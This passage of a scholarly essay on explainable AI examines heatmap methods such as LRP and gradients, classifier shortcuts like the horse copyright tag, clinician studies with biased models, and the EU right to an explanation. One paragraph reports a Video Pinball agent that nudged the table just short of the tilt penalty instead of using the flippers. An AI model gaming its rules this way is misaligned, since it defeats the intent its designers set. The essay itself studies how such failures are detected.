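In symbols, let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j. Unit i then receives the relevance

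Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j, and the outer sum adds up what unit i receives from all the units it feeds.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. Scores can be negative. If the unit in the example had a third input of 1 with a weight of −4, its value would be 1, and the inputs would receive 3, 2 and −4.

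Relevance can be divided in several ways that all preserve the total, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different models and layers. Their "flat" rule divides relevance equally, which would give the two inputs in the first example 2.5 each. Another rule divides it in proportion to the squared weights, 9 and 1, which would give them 4.5 and 0.5. They used the flat rule for the last step down to the pixels in the horse classifier, which made its heatmaps coarser than the neural network's. The look of a heatmap therefore depends partly on which rule the researcher chooses.

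LRP also produces the same heatmap for both of the lamp networks described earlier. When only the first switch is up, both networks output 1. The relevance flows back through unit A in one network and through unit C in the other, but in both the first switch receives 1 and the second receives 0. Someone looking at the heatmap therefore can't answer the how-question of which network is controlling the lamp.

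### Gradients and integrated gradients

An older way to draw a heatmap is to use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. In the example with inputs 1 and 2, the gradients are the weights, 3 and 1, whatever the inputs are. LRP instead divides up the output the model gave among the inputs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient on a network that plays the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. LRP highlighted the ball. The gradient highlighted the area around it, because moving the ball there would change the predicted score most steeply. They considered LRP the clearer method. Its heatmaps are easier to read, but the two methods measure different things, and nobody had an independent record of what the network relied on.

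Gradients can miss a feature altogether. Suppose an output rises with its only input until the output reaches 1, then stays there. If the input is 2, changing it slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, even though the input raised the output to 1.

Integrated gradients avoid this by moving the input from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value and averaging the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 as the input moves from 0 to 1 and 0 as it moves from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

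### How researchers found and confirmed the shortcut

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. The horse classifier described small patches of an image with hand-designed features, summarised these as a long list of numbers (a Fisher vector), and gave the list to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier, which was not a neural network, with a deep network. Other researchers had trained the deep network on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and Lapuschkin's team adapted it to PASCAL VOC.

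On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5%, and the network had 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then checked the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same horse-themed online repository.

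When they then edited the tag out of the picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The network's output hardly changed, so the editing itself is unlikely to have spoiled the picture. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier output "horse". It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag made little difference to the network.

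The Fisher vector classifier used another shortcut besides the tag. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks all the heatmaps for one kind of object to the same small size and groups similar ones, so that a person only has to inspect the groups. For horses, it found four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two, which separated upright pictures from wide ones, they highlighted the tag.

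Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag by then, so this did not test whether SpRAy could find something unexpected. A better test came from the neural network, which had seemed free of such problems. SpRAy picked out a group of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders. The researchers had made these pictures square by copying the edge pixels outwards, which produced smooth bands of sky in pictures of planes in flight. Several other ways of making the pictures square all lowered the score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most. The researchers had inspected the heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing the pattern.

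### The tank story

Zednik illustrates the same use of heatmaps with a better-known story, which he admits is probably apocryphal. In the story, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs by relying on the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks under cloud.

Zednik thinks that LRP would probably have highlighted the clouds, and he lists who would have benefited: officers deciding whether to fire (executors), war-crimes investigators (examiners) and the tank crews (decision-subjects). The story shows why someone might want an answer to a why-question, but it is not evidence that heatmaps provide one, since nobody ever drew a heatmap for that network. It is also unclear whether a heatmap would have helped. Cloud cover darkens the whole picture, including the tank. If the network had relied on overall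 brightness, the relevance could have been spread over the entire image, and an officer might have seen nothing suspicious.

### When a heatmap answers a why-question

According to Zednik, heatmaps answer what-questions in fine detail, because they relate the output to individual pixels instead of the whole image. To answer a why-question, they also have to highlight something that people can recognise. In his example, a heatmap for a network that classifies handwritten digits highlights pixels that resemble a 2 and not a 7. He takes this to show that the network outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2.

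The copyright tag meets his condition, since anyone can recognise it. But someone who saw it highlighted in a single photograph would learn only that the tag raised that photograph's score, which answers a what-question. To answer the why-question, they would also need to know that photographs of horses in this collection tend to have the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues learned that from the pictures rather than from the heatmap. A user without access to the collection could only have guessed this.

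A viewer may also recognise the highlighted part without knowing which of its properties matters to the classifier. The borders of the aeroplane pictures were blue, bright and free of detail, and a heatmap would highlight the same area whichever of these properties the classifier used.

In another example, LRP showed that a network that played *Video Pinball* better than humans was ignoring the flippers, the levers that keep the ball from dropping out. Lapuschkin and colleagues learned what the network was doing only by watching the games. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it.

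### Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

All of this assumes that the heatmap reflects the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this is not always so ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They noticed that an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines and involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. To find out which methods depend on the model, they devised two tests:

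- In the model randomisation test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until nothing learned was left. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others.
- In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

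If a heatmap shows what a network has learned about how images relate to labels, it should change substantially in both tests. The researchers compared the heatmaps by eye and with several numerical measures, using networks that classify photographs, clothing and handwritten digits.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network still preserves the rough location of things in the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. In the first test, its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Nie and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

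Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient both gave mixed results. In one series of heatmaps, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The new heatmaps also remained numerically similar to the old ones if the researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative. When they took the signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A person looking at the heatmaps could easily have missed how much the scores had changed.

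Adebayo and colleagues found that the input dominates such heatmaps, especially when much of the image is empty. If black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the input gives them a score of 0 whatever the model's weights are, so only the object can receive a nonzero score. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to work around the same effect in the Atari games, where the black background would have received no relevance.

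This is a problem for Zednik's digits. His heatmaps came from LRP, and one common version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient in networks with the usual activation function and no biases. With such a method, the heatmap of a 2 on a black background would look like a 2 even if the network had learned nothing. So the resemblance Zednik relies on is not evidence that the network detects digits. For a heatmap to answer a why-question, the highlighted part must be recognisable, as Zednik requires, but the heatmap must also be sensitive to the model.

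The horse case does not depend on resemblance in this way, because nobody expected to see the tag, and cutting it out changed the classification.

The randomisation tests have critics too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that their results depend on the kind of images used. It describes modified tests whose images contain several objects, only one of which determines the right answer. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed these tests by highlighting the relevant object and producing different heatmaps for a random network. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it appeared in 2018, although its heatmaps still ignored the weights in other cases. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap for an ordinary network would be.

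Researchers still use the model randomisation test to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of HiT, an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. Randomising the model's weights changed the heatmaps considerably, though less on one of the two similarity measures. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really "sees". That goes too far, because a method can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. The test is useful for rejecting methods, but passing it does not establish that a heatmap is faithful.

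### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Suppose an engineer has to approve a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps would help someone in her position discover the problem. They deliberately built such shortcuts into models.

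They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and to distinguish ten breeds of dog. They gave the training images for one category a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background. To verify that a model had picked up the shortcut, they added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the category associated with it. In normal models trained for comparison, fewer than 10% did.

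So they knew what a correct heatmap would look like. For a model that relied on the tag, it should highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely actual heatmaps of tagged images resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

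| Method | Bone age: model relies on tag | Bone age: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal slightly better with the normal model than with the one that relied on the tag. Anyone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a sound model was relying on it. With the blurred background, the methods failed even when the model relied on it, scoring between 0.13 and 0.21 for bone age and no higher than 0.35 for dogs.

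To simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model's heatmaps on images without it. For bone age, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the engineer. The lower figures don't support this very well, since the heatmaps differed noticeably by the researchers' own standard. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a heatmap of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag.

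The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The three kinds were SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of the most influential training images, and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user illustrates with example images.

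Participants who had received no warning gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with heatmaps and 4 without any explanation. They gave the normal model a median of 4 in both conditions. So the heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The warning didn't change the flawed model's median rating with heatmaps. Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. But TCAV is of little use unless someone thinks to test for a tag.

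*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but not whether a person with a single model would notice it.

The horse case shows that people can use heatmaps to find an unsuspected shortcut, because nobody had told Lapuschkin and colleagues about the tag. But their circumstances were favourable. The tag was compact and visible in the pictures they inspected, they had a second classifier whose heatmaps looked quite different, and they could search the whole collection. They overlooked the less conspicuous border effect in the aeroplane pictures until SpRAy grouped the heatmaps. Grouping heatmaps may be a better way to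 find unknown shortcuts than showing people one at a time, although a single success is not enough to tell how often it would work.

### Treating the heatmap as a hypothesis

Zednik and Boelsen (2022) replied to such results that a heatmap is a hypothesis to be tested. Boge and Mosig (2025) defend a similar view in *Put it to the Test*. They want researchers to make the outputs of explainable AI, or the explanations based on them, testable like any other scientific explanation.

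This example helps answer an objection from some philosophers, who deny that heatmaps and similar outputs are explanations at all because they are nothing like the claims that usually make up explanations. A heatmap is a picture, and strictly speaking it is neither true nor false. But a researcher can still use it to make a testable claim, such as "the classifier relies on the copyright tag". If that claim is true, the classifier should miss horses when the tag is removed from their images, and it should find horses where there are none when the tag is present. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked both predictions.

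Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to explain why testing matters. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, and nobody understood why until the discovery of vitamin C. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had each made the remedy much less effective. A classifier that works well for reasons nobody has identified can fail in the same puzzling way, for instance when someone uses the horse classifier on photographs without tags.

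Researchers can also test a hypothesis about what a model has learned without looking at its internals. Boge and Mosig describe a technique from particle physics called data planing. Physicists suspected that a network that separated interesting collisions from background had learned certain physical quantities from the data. When they added these quantities to the data, the network hardly improved, but when they statistically removed the information about them, its performance collapsed. Cutting the tag out of the horse pictures tests the classifier in the same way, by removing the suspected regularity and checking whether the system still performs well.

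Boge and Mosig conclude that explainable AI, in a narrow sense, explains how a model works. In a broader sense, it can also help people understand the things in the world that make the model successful. This distinction resembles Zednik's contrast between looking inside and looking out, and it shows that a why-question can have more than one useful answer. The examiner of the horse classifier wanted to know whether it was relying on something irrelevant. A scientist may hope that the network has detected something relevant that nobody knew about, and could investigate an unfamiliar pattern in a heatmap for that reason.

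The results of 2018 and 2022 are less damaging if researchers treat heatmaps as hypotheses, because false alarms take time to check but a test can expose them. If the tag lights up in a normal model's heatmap, the researcher can remove it and see that the classification stays the same. Shortcuts that never show up in a heatmap are harder to deal with, since nobody forms a hypothesis about them. The blurred background was one such shortcut, and a change in overall brightness, as in the tank story, could be another.

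The reply also depends on who is looking at the heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues could edit pictures, run the classifier again and search the collection for tags, and engineers and auditors can often do the same. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a patient's scan usually has to decide without testing the classifier.

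## Heatmaps shown to doctors

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues published a randomised study in *JAMA* on how heatmaps affect doctors who must decide without testing the model. According to the university's press release on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make a model's logic explainable so that clinicians could review it. Because this review matters most when the model is wrong, Jabbour's team built some models that gave wrong answers for bad reasons.

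In Zednik's terms, the clinicians were executors with a why-question: when the model rates pneumonia as likely, is it responding to signs of pneumonia or to something else?

### A randomised study with biased models

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. They read descriptions, called vignettes, of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results, and a chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had each contributed, since a patient can have several of these at once.

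According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through two vignettes without help, six with a model's ratings, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A standard model produced the ratings for three of those six, and a deliberately biased model produced the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to also see heatmaps of the X-ray.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the heatmaps to make it obvious that the model relied entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. They expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the ratings.

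Without help, the clinicians got 73.0% of the assessments right. The table shows how far each kind of help moved them from that baseline.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, ratings and heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
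| Biased model, ratings and heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without heatmaps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Most of the drop was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses patients did not have.

Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have made matters slightly worse, done nothing, or recovered more than half of the loss. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than if they had never seen the biased model.

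The study was an online survey, so participants could not order another test and did not have to live with the outcome, as doctors in a hospital would. They were also younger than average. The survey covered the clinicians who decide on treatment, since they would use such a model, though specialists might understand the heatmaps better.

The areas highlighted in these heatmaps really were irrelevant to the illness, and clinicians could have recognised this. The main problem was not that the heatmaps failed to reflect the model, as randomisation tests showed for some methods. By Zednik's standard these heatmaps mostly failed, even though they correctly pointed to a fault in the model.

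### What a highlighted region leaves open

When a heatmap highlights bones, it shows the clinician only that this part of the picture raised the rating. The clinician has to work out, probably within a minute or two, that the relevant property of the bones is their density, that low density indicates old age, and that the model is therefore using age as a substitute for signs of infection.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that people have to guess which property of a highlighted region the model responded to. The copied borders of the aeroplane pictures posed the same problem. It is worse in medicine when the model highlights a plausible place. Suppose a heatmap for "pneumonia" covers the lower part of the right lung. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch caused by infection, to fluid caused by heart failure, or to a tube lying across the chest. A doctor who already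 suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the infection.

*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* notes that even when a heatmap highlights the part of a heartbeat recording where a cardiologist would look for a particular disorder, the model may not be reasoning about the heart as the cardiologist would. Slight noise in the recording can also move the highlighting a long way without changing the prediction. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a model for hip fractures may seem explainable while relying on things that merely tend to accompany fractures.

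Heatmaps are therefore better evidence against an output than for it. If a heatmap highlights only irrelevant areas, the doctor has a good reason to distrust the rating, but it can highlight the right area even when the model's reasons are bad. Jabbour's team tested heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant areas, the case in which they are most informative, and most of the harm remained.

### Whether later studies agree

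Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree about heatmaps, though some other kinds of explanation have done better. The broadest evidence comes from Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, who reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Thirty-seven of these studies used heatmaps or other feature attributions. Clinicians often said in questionnaires that they understood and trusted them, but in the better-designed experiments their diagnoses rarely improved:

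- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The last step was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed.
- Forty-five emergency physicians saw heatmaps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses.

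Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were made by hand. Heatmaps did not make the radiologists rely less on incorrect suggestions, even when the heatmaps came with numerical information. In another study, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

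Most of the 51 studies were small or had other weaknesses, and 21 did not measure whether explanations changed what clinicians did. Heatmaps also do not always persuade doctors. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that seven radiologists found the highlights for a muscle disease "very broad and generic". Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

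Some results favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising harmless moles.) The difference was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

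Ud Din and colleagues are most hopeful about explanations that make doctors compare possibilities. One system presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and another showed similar earlier cases. Both improved accuracy, but the studies included only 10 and 16 clinicians.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall record of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also counts that study among three in which reliance sometimes became over-reliance. Both findings can be true because clinicians' overall record can improve even if they become worse at rejecting incorrect recommendations.

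*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this happens, in an experiment on how people use AI advice. Some participants received only an overall recommendation, while others also received explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. The fuller advice made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct recommendations more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but rejected incorrect ones less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). The share of appropriate decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was right about three-quarters of the time. If it had been right half the time, the same behaviour would have raised that share only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

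*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports similar behavior among 46 physicians who used a language model. The model's answers sometimes came with citations, which, like heatmaps, give doctors a reason to accept an output. When the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% of the time without one.

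Jabbour's study does not fit this pattern exactly, because heatmaps did not increase the harm from biased models. The studies more consistently support a weaker conclusion, that doctors given an explanation of a wrong output seldom use it to find the error.

### Evidence of reliability instead of an explanation

Some philosophers have argued that doctors can do without explanations. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, in 2018. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the method works. Applied to computers, it implies that people may trust an output if the process behind it usually gives correct results.

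As Boge summarises the argument, researchers can establish this by extensive testing, by cross-validation (repeatedly testing a model on different parts of the data held back from training) and by robustness analysis (checking that the results survive changes in the method). None of these methods requires a transparent model. Alex John London argued similarly in 2019 that, in medicine, a system's demonstrated accuracy should come before its explainability.

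In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) considers a model that classifies a mole as cancerous. A doctor will order a biopsy, which will show whether the model is right. Robbins argues that learning the model relied on the shape of the mole's edge would add nothing of ethical importance, because the doctor already has control over the diagnosis. Robbins thinks such an explanation could still interest researchers, who might discover an unknown sign of skin cancer.

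The argument works well for positive results on moles, but a doctor who believes a mistaken "benign" result may never order the biopsy. Many diagnoses also have no test equivalent to a biopsy. For the patients with respiratory failure in a later study by Jabbour's team, several physicians had to review the records afterwards to establish the right diagnosis, but the treating doctor has to begin treatment before anyone can do such a review.

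A more general difficulty is that a model's average reliability can differ from its reliability for a particular patient. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are over 80. The model is right about 855 of the 900 younger patients and 45 of the 100 older ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who knows only this figure has good reason to trust the model in general and no reason to distrust it for an 85-year-old, even though it was wrong about most of the patients over 80.

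A reliabilist can rightly reply that the hospital should have measured accuracy separately for older patients, since this would protect them better than a heatmap would. But the hospital can only do this for groups that someone has thought of, and there are too many combinations of age, illness, scanner and medical history to test them all. Explanations can suggest which groups to test. For example, an examiner who saw bones highlighted in many X-rays could check whether the model was using age, given enough time and data. So heatmaps may help patients more when examiners use them before the hospital adopts a model than when doctors see them during a diagnosis.

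Some philosophers also doubt that people can assess a model's reliability without any understanding of the model. Boge cites Duede, who argues that estimating reliability may require knowing whether the model obeys certain principles, and Scorzato, who argues that the uncertainty of a model's predictions is harder to assess when the model is less interpretable. These arguments concern science, but a hospital has a similar problem if it wants to use a model on patients unlike those in the tests. Similarly, the navy's evidence for lemons did not show that limes would be much less effective.

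### Warning the doctor about a single output

Evidence of reliability can even make errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

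Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that a good record can lead even experts to follow a bad suggestion, although this system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, making it much less reliable than it seemed from its first ten suggestions. None of the radiologists received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

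Doctors might therefore benefit most from a warning that a particular output is doubtful. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* suggests that communicating uncertainty may matter more than explaining outputs, because clinicians need to know when to be suspicious, for instance with borderline cases, rare variants or bones that already contain metal implants. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* asked experts what they wanted from a model that reads chest X-rays. They wanted to know why it had flagged something, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail, but did not ask for full access to its internals.

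*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of warning, in which the model withholds doubtful predictions. In another online study of respiratory failure, 259 clinicians each treated three patients without help and six with a model. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of those hidden, because real systems sometimes withhold good predictions too.

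On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when they worked alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding these predictions raised the figure to 55%. Clinicians then treated 41% of the cases that did not need treatment, about the same as when they worked alone (40%), but failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed it, compared with 31% alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a hidden prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

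The researchers used the right answers to decide what to hide. A hospital wouldn't have those answers, so its system would miss some of its own errors and the warnings would probably work less well. The increase in missed treatments was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools at work. Experience with them may help, but the experienced clinicians differed in other ways, such as being more likely to be physicians.

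### Proximate and ultimate aims

Boge's distinction between proximate and ultimate aims makes these results easier to interpret. He borrows it from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained why a warbler had flown south on a particular day in August. The proximate cause was a mass of cold air, while the ultimate causes included the lack of food in winter. Boge thinks people who use explainable AI have the proximate aim of explaining some aspect of a model to somebody. Their ultimate aim is whatever they want the explanation for, which may have nothing to do with explaining anything.

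Boge objects that accounts like Zednik's mostly describe proximate aims. They specify who should receive an explanation of what, but not why anyone should want it. In medical practice, he suggests, the ultimate aim is to use the most reliable methods with patients' consent, or simply to save lives. In legal settings it is to establish who is responsible, and in science it is to understand the phenomena under study. Boge concludes that the ultimate aim depends on the context in which people use a system, not on the individual stakeholder.

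The medical studies give Boge considerable support. Heatmaps have done better on questionnaires about whether doctors understand and like them, which measure progress towards the proximate aim, than on diagnostic accuracy, which is much closer to the ultimate aim. The objection applies less to Zednik than Boge suggests, because Zednik does ask whether people can perform their roles. But someone who applied Zednik's table mechanically, and gave every executor a heatmap because executors ask why-questions, would have no way to tell if patients were no better off.

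Boge also thinks explanations can serve the ultimate aim indirectly, by making people more willing to accept a reliable method. In the poll about surgeons, for instance, an explanation of how the robot worked might have persuaded more people to choose it. This benefits patients only if the method is reliable. An explanation that makes doctors more likely to follow a biased model does harm, so someone still has to check by other means whether the model is reliable.

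### Whether the doctor or the patient decides

Boge's claim that aims vary with the context and not with the person is most convincing for diagnosis, where the doctor, the patient and the hospital all want to know whether the patient has pneumonia. It is less convincing for treatment. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the best option for a terminally ill patient depends on how that person weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. Two patients in the same ward can therefore have different ultimate aims, even if their doctor uses the same system for both.

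The patient's say over treatment also led Tomsett and colleagues to debate who the executor is. They listed both patients and medical professionals, and added that a parent or another representative may be the executor if the patient is a child or is not of sound mind.

One way to resolve this is to assign the role separately for each decision. The doctor decides on the diagnosis, and a heatmap of an X-ray is meant to help with that. The patient then decides whether to accept a treatment, usually without seeing the model's output. To decide well, the patient needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right and what each option would involve. An answer to the doctor's why-question helps the patient only through the doctor's judgement, so if a biased model has misled the doctor, the patient will consent based on the same mistake.

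In an emergency, a doctor may have to decide on the treatment as well as the diagnosis. For example, a patient with acute respiratory failure may be too ill to choose, and there may be no representative available to choose for them.

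## A refused credit applicant and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had carried out the check. In Zednik's terms, CK was a decision-subject with a why-question. She wanted to know which facts about her had led to the rating. She had to ask a company with a commercial interest in telling her little, whereas a hospital patient can ask a doctor what a model's output means, and both want the diagnosis to be right.

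The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the rating, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but she could not understand from this how it had arrived at the score. D&B still disclosed nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

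CK challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said D&B would also have to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the rest. She had good reason to check, because what D&B had already told her indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

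The judgment does not describe D&B's system as a neural network or any other kind of machine learning. A formula with factors and intervals sounds more like a conventional scorecard. CK's difficulty seems to have come from corporate secrecy rather than the system's complexity, but the Vienna court's questions were general enough that the answers also apply to systems nobody fully understands.

### What the Court of Justice decided

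The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain decisions about them automatically. Lawyers had long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and Zednik left the question open in 2019. The Court of Justice settled it in February 2025, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it.

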